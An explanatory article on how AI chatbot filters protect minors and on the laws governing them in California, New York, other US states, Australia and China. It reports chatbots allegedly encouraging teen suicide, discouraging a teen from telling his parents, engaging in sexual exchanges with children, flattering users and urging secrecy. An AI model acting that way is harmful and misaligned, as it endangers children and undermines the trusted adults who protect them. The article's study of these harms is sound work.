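# Content safety filtering for minors in AI chatbots

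## How chatbot filters for minors work and why they became law

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Character.AI, is a computer program that answers people's messages in ordinary language. Content safety filtering for minors means checking the messages that users under 18 send to a chatbot, and the replies it gives, to keep certain material from reaching them. The filters mostly target encouragement of suicide or self-harm, sexual content, and chatbot behavior that keeps a child talking or makes the child emotionally dependent on the program. For the first few years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, companies largely decided for themselves what to check. Legislators in several countries have since set some of the requirements by law.

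The *operator* is the company that makes a chatbot available to the public. A *safeguard* is any measure meant to stop prohibited content or conduct, including the training of the underlying model, time limits and limits on memory. A *filter* is a safeguard that checks a message, a reply or a whole conversation against a policy and allows or blocks it. A *companion chatbot* can sustain a human-like social relationship with a user over many conversations, though statutory definitions vary. Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, is the usual example. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature by its Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), argues that the category is of little use for policy because people also turn to general-purpose chatbots for company and run the same risks.

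### How many minors use chatbots, and for what

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 conducted in autumn 2025, found that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten used them daily. Only about half of the parents thought their teenager used one. The most common purposes were finding information (57%), schoolwork (54%) and fun (47%). Far fewer teenagers had used a chatbot for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%).

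Younger children also use chatbots. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that 67% of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 surveyed in March 2026 had used one, ranging from 58% of those aged 9 to 12 to 77% of those aged 16 and 17. A second Common Sense Media survey, summarised in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), found that 65% used them in their free time, including 36% of nine-year-olds. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Common Sense Media also takes part in the policy debate. It sponsored a California bill on chatbots for minors in 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a later bill. Still, its figures for teenagers are only slightly higher than Pew's, and half a year of growth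 would roughly explain the difference.

It is much harder to measure how many minors treat a chatbot as company, because the answer depends on how the question is asked. In the March survey, 37% of children who used any kind of AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. Pew's figure was 12%, but Pew counted all teenagers, including those who don't use AI, and asked about getting support. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), an older release from Common Sense Media, gave the much higher figure in its title and described half of teenagers as regular users. Outside the United States, the best recent numbers come from a Gallup poll of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22, some of them adults, in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a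 companion.

Both Gallup and Common Sense Media found more loneliness among the young people who relied on AI most. In the March survey, 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. Neither survey can show whether lonely children seek out chatbots or chatbots make children lonelier, and both research teams say so.

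### How the issue reached legislators

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in federal court. Garcia alleged that her son had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, as Dawn reported. She also alleged, according to eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits*, that the platform had no means of alerting an adult when a user expressed thoughts of self-harm.

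Juliana Peralta of Colorado started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year, according to *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026). Her family also sued over Character.AI, alleging that the chatbots had sexually explicit exchanges with her.

The defendants settled both cases, and three more, in January 2026. The cases were in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. The companies did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). That period ended in April. Because the parties settled, no jury considered the claim that a chatbot had contributed to either death.

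Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, at age 16. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August, and the case is still open. They allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from telling them. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also claim that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm. On the day they sued, OpenAI published a post listing safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content.

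In February 2026 a California court joined twelve suits against OpenAI into one proceeding, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reported. The Raine suit appears in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The latest step on record came in August 2026, when the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Such appointments come well before any trial. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. The same week, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compared their complaints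 to those Meta had settled in August over teenagers and social media.

Two events in 2025 made chatbot safety more than a concern for individual families. In August, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document setting rules for the company's chatbots allowed them to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. Better detection cannot fix this kind of failure, because a filter enforces a written policy and here the policy itself was at fault. In September, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of their companion chatbots on children: Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the parent company of Character.AI. The Commission issued the orders to gather information for a study and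 did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

California passed its first companion chatbot law, SB 243, in 2025. In 2026 legislators in more than 30 states introduced almost 100 chatbot bills. By JCOTS's count, 16 states had passed one by the end of July, and ten of them included provisions specifically for minors. The focus on minors is partly tactical. A White House executive order had discouraged states from passing onerous AI laws but exempted "child safety protections", and several states wrote their bills to fit the exemption.

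Lawmakers moved quickly on limited evidence. JCOTS found growing evidence that chatbot use is associated with emotional harm, in adults as well as minors, but little to show that it causes harm across a whole population. It still recommended legislation because, in its view, voluntary promises by social media companies had mostly failed and lawmakers had waited too long for firm evidence. It also advised lawmakers to target design features, such as those that prolong conversations, in preference to content. This advice is a reason not to rely on filters alone, because a chatbot can foster dependence without producing objectionable content.

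### One message through the system

Operators arrange their systems differently and publish little about them, but the usual sequence has five stages. Suppose a 15-year-old types "I can't do this any more" into a chatbot.

In the first stage, before the user sends a message, the system needs an *age signal*, an indication of whether the user is a minor, to decide which policy applies. Methods of getting this signal are called *age assurance*. The user may enter a birth date or show an identity document, or the operator may estimate age from behaviour. Each method can fail; for example, a child can enter a false date, and some chatbots, including ChatGPT, work without an account.

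Next, the system passes the user's message to a *classifier*, a model that sorts text into categories such as self-harm encouragement or sexual content. For each category, the classifier produces a *score*, a number for how likely the text is to belong there. The filter acts when a score is above a set *threshold*. It can *block* a text by keeping a user's message from the chatbot or the chatbot's reply from the user. For example, if a hypothetical system sets the threshold for sexual content at 0.8 for adults and 0.5 for minors, a message that scores 0.6 is allowed from an adult but blocked from a minor. An error in the age signal can therefore make every later check use the wrong threshold.

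However, a filter should seldom block a message about despair. The teenager in the example has not asked for anything prohibited, and an error notice would be a poor answer to someone in distress. It makes more sense for a high score at this stage to change how the system responds, for instance by giving the model stricter instructions or preparing a referral to a helpline.

In the third stage, the model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, repeatedly calculating which token is likely to come next. Developers train models to avoid harmful answers, and a well-trained model will often produce a *refusal*, a reply in which the chatbot declines to answer. This training is a safeguard separate from the filter. Another effect of training works against this safeguard and can lead a model to agree with a despairing teenager when it shouldn't. When developers use people's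 ratings to make a model more helpful, the model also tends to become more agreeable and to endorse what the user already believes, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Fourth, a classifier scores the reply. This second check matters because an innocent question can draw a harmful answer and the model's training sometimes fails. Many chatbots display a reply while the model is still producing it, so the check may have to work on unfinished text and cut the reply off.

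In the last stage, the system delivers the reply if nothing has crossed a threshold. Otherwise, it can replace the reply with a refusal or a safer answer. If the user shows signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, it can send a *crisis referral*, a message directing the user to a helpline or other service, either alone or alongside the model's response.

Filters can miss prohibited content or block acceptable content, so describing their accuracy takes two numbers. *Recall* is the share of prohibited items that a filter catches. The *false-positive rate* is the share of acceptable items that it wrongly blocks, such as a question about puberty for a biology class. Lowering the threshold for blocking usually raises both. Companies and journalists often quote a *block rate* instead, which is the share of some set of messages that a filter blocks. Readers can't interpret this figure without knowing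 what the set contains. A 90% block rate is good for a collection of abusive messages but would make the product useless if it applied to homework questions.

### Why a conversation is harder to filter than a post

Many of the methods for keeping harmful material from children were developed for websites and social media, where people post material for others to see. Because a post exists before most people see it, a platform can examine it once, compare it with known prohibited images, remove it and keep copies from returning. A chatbot generates each reply when a user asks for it, and the next user who asks the same thing may get different words. JCOTS noted that even a model's developers cannot know in advance how it will answer a given prompt. The operator therefore cannot inspect replies ahead of time and has to check each one within moments. The replies also come from the operator's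 own product, which helps explain why the families sued under product liability law, the area of law covering defective goods.

Privacy makes the problem worse because a chatbot's reply usually has only one reader, here a child, while any of a public post's many readers may report it. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 17% of the children who had used chatbots recalled being shown something that "wasn't OK" or was not meant for their age. Only a third of those children told a trusted adult. The group is small, roughly 140 children, and "wasn't OK" was their own judgement, so the survey cannot measure how often filters fail. It does suggest an operator who waits for complaints will hear about only a minority of the failures.

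Filters also have difficulty because a message's meaning depends on what came before it. "I can't do this any more" is probably about algebra if it follows twenty minutes of algebra, but after three weeks of messages about hopelessness it could be a sign of suicidal thoughts. A classifier that receives only the latest message will give both the same score. The chatbot's own messages also need context. "I'm always here for you" is harmless once, but could discourage a child from seeing friends if the chatbot says it every night when she mentions plans to see one. To detect these patterns, the filter has to process earlier messages, and perhaps earlier conversations, which takes more computing power and requires the operator to keep and process more of a child's private conversations.

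## Content that US law requires chatbots to keep from minors

State legislatures in the United States have begun to write parts of the policies that chatbot filters enforce. California has some of the most detailed rules, in two statutes passed a year apart, and the newer statute replaces much of the older one.

### California's first law, SB 243

SB 243 took effect in January 2026. Its text, in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), contains two duties about content. An operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users of any age unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content", including crisis referrals for users who express such thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from producing visual material of sexually explicit conduct or "directly stating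 that the ...".

SB 243's sexual-content duty is narrow in practice because chatbots mostly produce text. A chatbot can play a character in a written sexual scene with a 14-year-old without producing an image or telling the child to do anything. Governor Gavin Newsom later described SB 243 as preventing chatbots from producing "sexually explicit material", which is much broader than the statute.

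Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, tried to close this gap with another bill, SB 300. The January 2026 version in GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026) deleted "visual" and "reasonable measures", so operators would have had to prevent such material outright. The Assembly moved the bill to its inactive file on 30 August 2026. Padilla's larger bill, SB 1119, passed instead.

### The fourteen outputs in Adam's Law

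Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, along with other bills on children's internet use (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). The legislators who wrote it called it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. The Senate had passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4 (California State Senate, *A Victory for Children*). Its main duties begin on 1 July 2027.

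CalMatters (2026) reproduces the chaptered text, meaning the version that became law. Section 21812(d)(5) lists fourteen kinds of output that an operator must take "reasonable measures" to prevent when the user is under 18. Four of them concern harmful subjects:

- encouraging the child towards self-harm, suicidal ideation, narcotics, alcohol or disordered eating, or towards causing others physical or severe emotional harm
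- attempting to diagnose or treat the child's physical, mental or behavioural health, unless the chatbot is a federally regulated medical device
- engaging in obscene matter or sexual abuse material with the child
- depicting the child or anyone else in such material, including in a sexual deepfake

The other ten concern the way the chatbot relates to the child, or the money it might make from the relationship:

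- discouraging the child from taking health or safety concerns to a professional or suitable adult
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- claiming to be sentient, conscious, capable of emotion or human
- soliciting gifts or purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going
- carrying advertising that breaks the act's separate advertising rules
- expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child
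- claiming to understand the child because of a special or unique relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- using excessive praise or flattery that is out of proportion to the context
- encouraging the child to get round parental controls or hide their use

Because the list uses the verb "encouraging", it does not stop a chatbot from telling a child what alcohol does to the liver or how doctors treat anorexia. The act also expressly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. A filter that blocks by topic will therefore block far more than the law requires. To follow the statute closely, a filter has to distinguish discussing a subject from encouraging it, which is harder for a classifier.

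Unlike SB 243, the sexual-content clauses cover written material, which closes the gap that SB 300 was aimed at. They also differ in using the narrow term "obscene matter", which California's Penal Code limits to material that appeals to a prurient interest, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A sexual passage could fall outside that definition and still be unsuitable for a 13-year-old. If the chatbot is playing the child's partner, the clause on romantic interest would still cover the passage.

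Some of the relationship clauses are hard to apply to a single reply. Read literally, the clause on emotion covers "I'm so glad you told me", which a chatbot might write several times in an ordinary conversation. An operator could train its model not to use such phrases, though legislators probably did not have them in mind.

On their wording alone, the two statutes may also leave California with no sexual-content duty specific to minors in the first half of 2027. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors and gives no delayed date for the deletion. New California laws usually take effect on the following 1 January, but the fourteen-item list doesn't start until July. The self-harm protocol would continue, since it covers everyone. An operator would be unwise to rely on this reading and switch off a filter for six months, partly because families can still sue under product liability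 law.

### New York and the other states

New York's rules will take effect sooner, on 1 January 2027, under S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. These include pretending to be human, encouraging self-harm and having lewd conversations with children (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the bill, also lists promoting disordered eating and substance abuse, and encouraging a child to keep conversations secret or avoid trusted adults.

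New York goes further than California in one respect. Before the signing, the law firm Fox Rothschild noted that the New York bill covers any output that states or implies a personal or professional relationship with the user, as well as flattery and anything framed as the AI's own opinion. That description would cover a chatbot telling a child "I'm your friend." California's law would cover the same sentence only if it fit a narrower clause, such as the one on special relationships.

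The New York law also covers a wide range of products. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) quotes a definition that includes any generative system giving "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language. A customer service bot or research assistant is exempt only if it can't discuss other topics. The prohibitions also protect users whose age the company hasn't checked. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and Levy reports that penalties could include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data.

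For the remaining states, the fullest comparison is *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026), by Tobey, Carr and Atleson of the law firm DLA Piper. It came out just before California and New York enacted their newest laws. All twelve laws require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and making crisis referrals. Ten add duties for minors; the exceptions are Rhode Island's law and an older one in New York. The laws in Colorado (HB 26-1263), Connecticut (Public Act 26-15), Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska apply to any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", so they can cover homework helpers as well as simulated romantic partners. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill in mid-2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

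The table below compares the two newest laws with notable provisions elsewhere. Some entries in the last column are crisis-protocol duties, which concern what the user expresses, so they don't prohibit an output.

| Category | California, SB 1119 | New York, S9051B | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Encouraging either | Promoting either | Crisis protocols in every state compared; Connecticut and Rhode Island extend theirs to violence against others |
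| Drugs, alcohol and disordered eating | Encouraging any of them | Promoting substance abuse or disordered eating | Georgia and Washington include self-harm related to eating disorders in crisis protocols |
| Sexual content | Obscene matter, sexual abuse material, sexual deepfakes | Lewd conversations | Colorado names specific types of explicit content; most others cover sexually explicit content generally |
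| Romance and relationships | Romantic interest; claims of a special relationship | Stating or implying a personal or professional relationship | Many laws cover romantic interactions |
| Dependence and isolation | Encouraging emotional reliance; discouraging breaks or talking to adults; excessive flattery | Flattery; encouraging secrecy or avoidance of trusted adults | Colorado covers replies that simulate emotional dependence or isolation |
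| Claims to be human | Claiming to be human, sentient or capable of emotion | Suggesting it is human or misleading the child about sentience | Washington bars claims to be human for users of all ages; several others do so for minors |
| Health and professional advice | Diagnosing or treating the child | Implying a professional or authority role | Connecticut covers offers of mental health services; Colorado restricts claims to be a health care provider, dietitian or attorney |

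### What the law expects of an imperfect filter

Every filter misses something, so an operator needs to know how many misses the law allows. Neither California statute sets a required block rate or any other numerical limit on misses, and Tobey and colleagues describe none in the other states. The laws state their standards in words, and the choice of standard can matter more than the list of content categories.

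"Reasonable measures" is the most common standard. It concerns the operator's precautions, so a prohibited reply does not by itself prove a violation. If a filter catches 98% of the replies that encourage self-harm, a court would have to decide whether a careful operator would have done more to stop the rest. It might consider whether the company had tested the filter, whether it knew about the weakness and how fast it acted. Penalties in SB 1119 also depend on fault, with a maximum of $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue separately, but a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress.

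Colorado requires "technically feasible measures" for specified types of explicit sexual content and "reasonable measures" for replies that simulate emotional dependence or isolation. The division makes some sense because explicit sexual content is easier to recognise than a slow build-up of dependence. In its ordinary meaning, "technically feasible" gives operators less room to cite cost or inconvenience as an excuse. An operator whose filter catches 98% of explicit content may fall short if a filter that catches 99.5% exists and would work in its product, and the standard would rise as filters improve. The two standards could still be similar in practice, because Colorado's attorney general has proposed rules under which the availability and effectiveness of safeguards, along with the operator's testing and monitoring, would count in judging compliance with either.

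Connecticut takes a fundamentally different approach. Its law forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. The test is what the chatbot could do, regardless of how much care the operator took. Tobey and colleagues describe Connecticut's list of harmful interactions as broader than those of the other states they compared.

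Connecticut's "reasonably foreseeable" standard is demanding because chatbots send so many replies. If each reply independently has a probability *p* of being prohibited, the chance of at least one prohibited reply among *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Even a system with a one-in-a-million failure rate has a more than 99% chance of at least one failure if it sends five million replies to minors. On a literal reading, the operator could foresee that failure and so could not lawfully offer the chatbot to minors. A court might well avoid this result by reading "reasonably foreseeable" to mean a realistic danger in normal use. Until one does, the standard also gives operators a reason to avoid thorough testing, because a test that uncovers a rare failure may be evidence that the failure was foreseeable. By contrast, thorough testing helps the operator's defence under a "reasonable measures" rule.

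California nearly adopted the same standard. AB 1064, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have prohibited offering a companion chatbot to children unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of behaviour. The legislative analysis in the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) lists them:

1. encouraging self-harm, suicidal ideation, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
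2. offering unsupervised mental health therapy, or discouraging the child from seeking help
3. encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
4. engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions
5. putting validation of the child's beliefs or desires ahead of factual accuracy or safety
6. optimising for engagement at the expense of these safeguards

The original version of AB 1064 would also have banned social scoring and some facial recognition for children, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). Newsom vetoed a narrower version in October 2025, warning that its restrictions were so broad that they might shut minors out of chatbots altogether. He promised to work on a replacement, which became SB 1119. It keeps much of AB 1064's list of behaviours but puts them under a "reasonable measures" standard. California and Connecticut therefore now prohibit similar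 things, but under standards that could affect operators very differently.

New York's law isn't quite like either of them. Operators break it by offering a prohibited "design feature", and one stray reply may not count as one. But the definition Bot Mutiny quotes covers what happens "at any point in a conversation", so a safeguard that holds for the first hour and fails in the third could be a problem even if it passed every short test.

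### Objections from industry and replies from child-safety groups

The trade associations objected to AB 1064 mainly because, they said, no general-purpose chatbot could comply without excluding everyone under 18. According to the legislative analysis, a coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that a chatbot's weight-loss tips may help most people who ask for them but harm someone with an eating disorder, which the chatbot cannot detect unless the user mentions it. The coalition also asked how a chatbot that must never put comfort ahead of accuracy should answer a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real, or a child who asks whether a sick parent will die.

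These objections to AB 1064 are good, but they have less force against SB 1119, which has no clause about factual accuracy and doesn't hold an operator liable for every reply that turns out badly.

Industry groups also opposed SB 1119, at least in its earlier drafts, according to a July 2026 summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the ban on diagnosing or treating a child did not separate harmful conduct from ordinary, well-meant conversation. The coalition also called the draft's ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies subjective, and the American Innovators Network, which represents startups, thought the term too vague to comply with. The trade group TechNet objected that SB 243 had only just come into force, so legislators did not yet know whether it was working, and that operators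 would have to follow two overlapping sets of rules about minors.

Legislators addressed some of these points. The final act replaces "excessively sycophantic" with excessive praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context", which a person can at least look for in a transcript. Deleting SB 243's duties towards minors removed much of the overlap but may leave a gap in 2027. The act keeps the clause on diagnosis, and it remains unclear how much a chatbot can say when a child asks about a headache. TechNet was right that there was little evidence about SB 243, but waiting for more evidence would have left written sexual role-play outside California's chatbot rules in the meantime.

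Child-safety groups reply that the harms come from product design, which companies can change. Common Sense Media, which sponsored AB 1064, and its allies told the legislature that companies deliberately simulate intimacy to keep children engaged. They also said that in their own tests, chatbots from Meta, Character.AI and others "easily" produced harmful sexual content and dangerous advice. The groups have an interest in the outcome, but state attorneys general have heard similar accounts. In a December 2025 letter to AI companies, 42 attorneys general relayed parents' reports of chatbots that had told children to hide romantic relationships from their families, or had claimed to be a real person who felt abandoned. The letter helps explain why recent laws contain clauses on secrecy and on claims to be human, which a traditional list of forbidden subjects would not include.

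The evidence for the flattery clause is more indirect. The committee cites Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found that AI systems endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did, and that a single flattering exchange made participants less willing to repair a conflict. These findings are a good reason to worry about flattery in general, but they don't measure its effect on children.

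Many advocates considered the laws too weak. Earlier drafts of SB 243 would have banned reward features that draw children back and required outside audits. Some safety groups withdrew their support when those provisions were removed, according to Built In. CFT, a teachers' union, wanted SB 1119 to ban simulated friendship outright, and the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego asked California to borrow from New York's bill. Advocates also disagreed with one another. Early in 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed a ballot measure on chatbots, and other child-safety groups criticized both the text and the process. Children Now, one of the groups that preferred legislation, complained of "numerous loopholes". The two sponsors halted the measure, but its framework became a starting point for SB 1119.

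### The free-speech question

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and critics of the chatbot laws argue that it protects what a chatbot writes. The American Innovators Network made this argument against SB 1119's clause on sycophancy.

The Assembly committee's staff disagreed, arguing that a chatbot generates text one token at a time and does not convey a message that a person has already composed. They relied partly on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. The majority held that the First Amendment generally protects a platform's editorial choices, even when an algorithm carries them out. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that this protection may weaken as an AI system makes more of the decisions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that AI has no speech rights of its own,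 but that restrictions on it could still violate the rights of people. This could happen, according to Eugene Volokh and co-authors, if a small team shaped a model so carefully that its output expressed the team's views. Children also have some right to receive information, and the staff conceded that courts might extend it to a chatbot's replies.

Courts have said little so far about how the First Amendment applies to chatbot output. In May 2025 the federal judge in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI rejected the company's First Amendment defence and let the case proceed, but the parties settled before an appeal court could consider the issue. Similar arguments were pending in other cases as of July 2026, according to the committee's staff. Those suits seek compensation for particular injuries. A challenge to a statute would raise the separate issue of whether the state may prohibit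 whole categories of output in advance.

The staff's best argument is that SB 1119 mostly covers things an adult could face criminal charges or a lawsuit for saying to a child. That is persuasive for encouragement of suicide and for sexual material, but much less so for the relationship clauses, because an adult may lawfully flatter a child, claim a special understanding or invite the child to rely on them for support. If a court strikes down part of one of these laws, the relationship clauses seem the most vulnerable. SB 1119 is severable, so the rest of it could survive.

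Governors are taking the constitutional risk seriously. Less than a month after signing the law on minors, Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required every generative AI system to warn users that its information might be wrong. She objected that the bill ignored context and covered artistic and expressive content, according to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026). Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it on constitutional grounds. Her two decisions are consistent if one thinks a rule limited to children and named harms is easier to defend than a rule for everybody.

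### Congress

A federal law could make much of this variation between states irrelevant by setting a common standard or overriding the state rules. Tobey and colleagues noted in September 2026 that Congress was considering several chatbot proposals. One of the strictest is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. In its original form, it would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors at all, which is the outcome Newsom vetoed AB 1064 to avoid. At the end of October 2026, Levy described Congress as doing little to regulate AI, while President Trump was warning states not to do so themselves. For now, an operator with users across the country has to comply with each state's law, and the simplest way to do that may be to design its chatbot to meet the strictest one.

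## Rules in Australia, China, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Australia and China have binding rules on what companion chatbots may offer to minors. The United Kingdom has given its ministers the power to make such rules, but they have not yet used it for chatbots. The European Union relies mostly on general laws about AI and online platforms.

### Australia

Australia regulates chatbots through industry codes. Trade associations write the codes. The eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, registers and enforces them if she is satisfied that they contain "appropriate community safeguards", according to eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*. The Age-Restricted Material Codes, which aim to keep adult material from people under 18, have applied to chatbots since 9 March 2026. They also cover app stores, search engines,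 games and pornography sites.

The codes apply to generative AI systems in general, and an operator's duties depend on what its chatbot can produce. If a companion chatbot can generate sexually explicit material, high-impact violence or self-harm material, the operator must confirm that a user is 18 or older before letting them access that material, according to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*. The operator can check at login or when the user asks for the material, or it can stop the chatbot from generating the material for anyone. Companion chatbots must also provide crisis and mental health information.

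The regulator defines these categories broadly. Its definition of pornography includes "high-impact text-based sexual content", so it can cover written role-play. Its definition of self-harm material includes both encouragement of and instructions for suicide, self-injury or disordered eating, so it would cover a chatbot's neutral description of a method. California's law is less clear on whether such a description is covered, because it uses the word "encouraging".

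None of the categories concerns flattery or emotional dependence. When Commissioner Julie Inman Grant registered the codes in 2025, she did cite anecdotal reports of children as young as ten talking to AI companions for up to five hours a day.

The maximum penalty of A$49.5 million per breach applies to breaching a direction to comply with a code, so an operator whose filter fails once is unlikely to face it straight away. The regulator says it will act against "systemic non-compliance".

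### What eSafety found at four companion services

In October 2025, before the codes applied to chatbots, the regulator, eSafety, used a separate power to question four companion services: Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. It published their answers, which describe their practices from July to September 2025, in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*.

Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi all lacked robust age checks and relied on app store ratings or on users stating their own age. Only Character.AI directed users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages. Chub AI and Nomi didn't check both inputs and outputs across all the models they used, and Chai didn't check all its outputs. Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation.

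The companies also reported how many user complaints they had confirmed as breaches of their own terms of service. For self-harm, Character.AI confirmed 642 worldwide in the three months, Chai 28 and Nomi two. These numbers are not a fair way to rank the services, because Character.AI was much more popular, at least among Australian children, and Chub AI's terms didn't mention self-harm, so a complaint about it could not count as a breach. The report relies on what the companies told the regulator, so it is good evidence that some safeguards were missing, but not of how well the others worked.

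These four services reach only a small share of Australian children. In eSafety's 2026 survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, 79% had used an AI assistant or companion, but only 8% had used a companion, including 5% who had used Character.AI. However, 54% of the children who had used either kind had used one for "companion-type purposes", such as getting health advice or talking about their feelings. This supports the view of Virginia's technology commission that general-purpose chatbots carry many of the same risks as companions.

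eSafety reported that all four companies made changes after receiving the notices. Chub AI withdrew from Australia. Character.AI introduced age assurance there and removed the chat function from its version for under-18s. Chai ended free access to its companions, which probably deters some children but is not an age check. Nomi promised further age assurance. The two largest changes, at Chub AI and Character.AI, protected children by removing their access to the chatbots rather than by improving the filters.

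### China

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures on human-like ("anthropomorphic") AI interaction services in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide "ongoing emotional interaction". Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says that customer service bots, question-answering tools, work assistants and educational services are outside the rules if they don't involve such interaction. The law firm also thinks the rules are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad.

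The best-known provision bars operators from offering minors virtual intimate relationships, such as a virtual partner or family member. Operators need a guardian's consent to provide other human-like services to children under 14. They must also take steps to identify minors and keep them in a "minor mode" with time limits and regular reminders that the chatbot isn't real. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, read summaries of their child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending.

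For users of all ages, the Measures also prohibit chatbots from encouraging, glorifying or hinting at suicide or self-harm, and from producing obscene content. For minors, the ban extends to anything that may lead them to imitate unsafe behaviour, develop "extreme emotions" or pick up unhealthy habits. That wording is so broad that a cautious operator might block a discussion of a sad novel. The same article bars content that promotes "historical nihilism" or violates "socialist core values", so an operator's filter must enforce political censorship as well as child protection.

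China's rules on dependence go further than Australia's. Operators may not cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence, damage users' real relationships or design a service to replace real social contact. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the operator must remind them that they are talking to an AI and display how long they have been using the service after every two hours of continuous use. Chen Liang, a Chinese law dean quoted in Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026), expects the rules to push companies away from immersive products that are hard to stop using. But the same article reports that the Measures encourage companies to expand into childcare. A childcare companion that a small child talks to every day could easily create the attachment that the rules forbid.

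Under the Chinese rule, an operator that detects a threat to life, including an intention to commit suicide, must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, so it has to collect those details when the user signs up. California's crisis referral rule only requires the operator to direct the user to help. The Chinese rule is more likely to involve an adult, but a false alarm does more harm, and some teenagers may stop confiding in a chatbot that could alert their parents.

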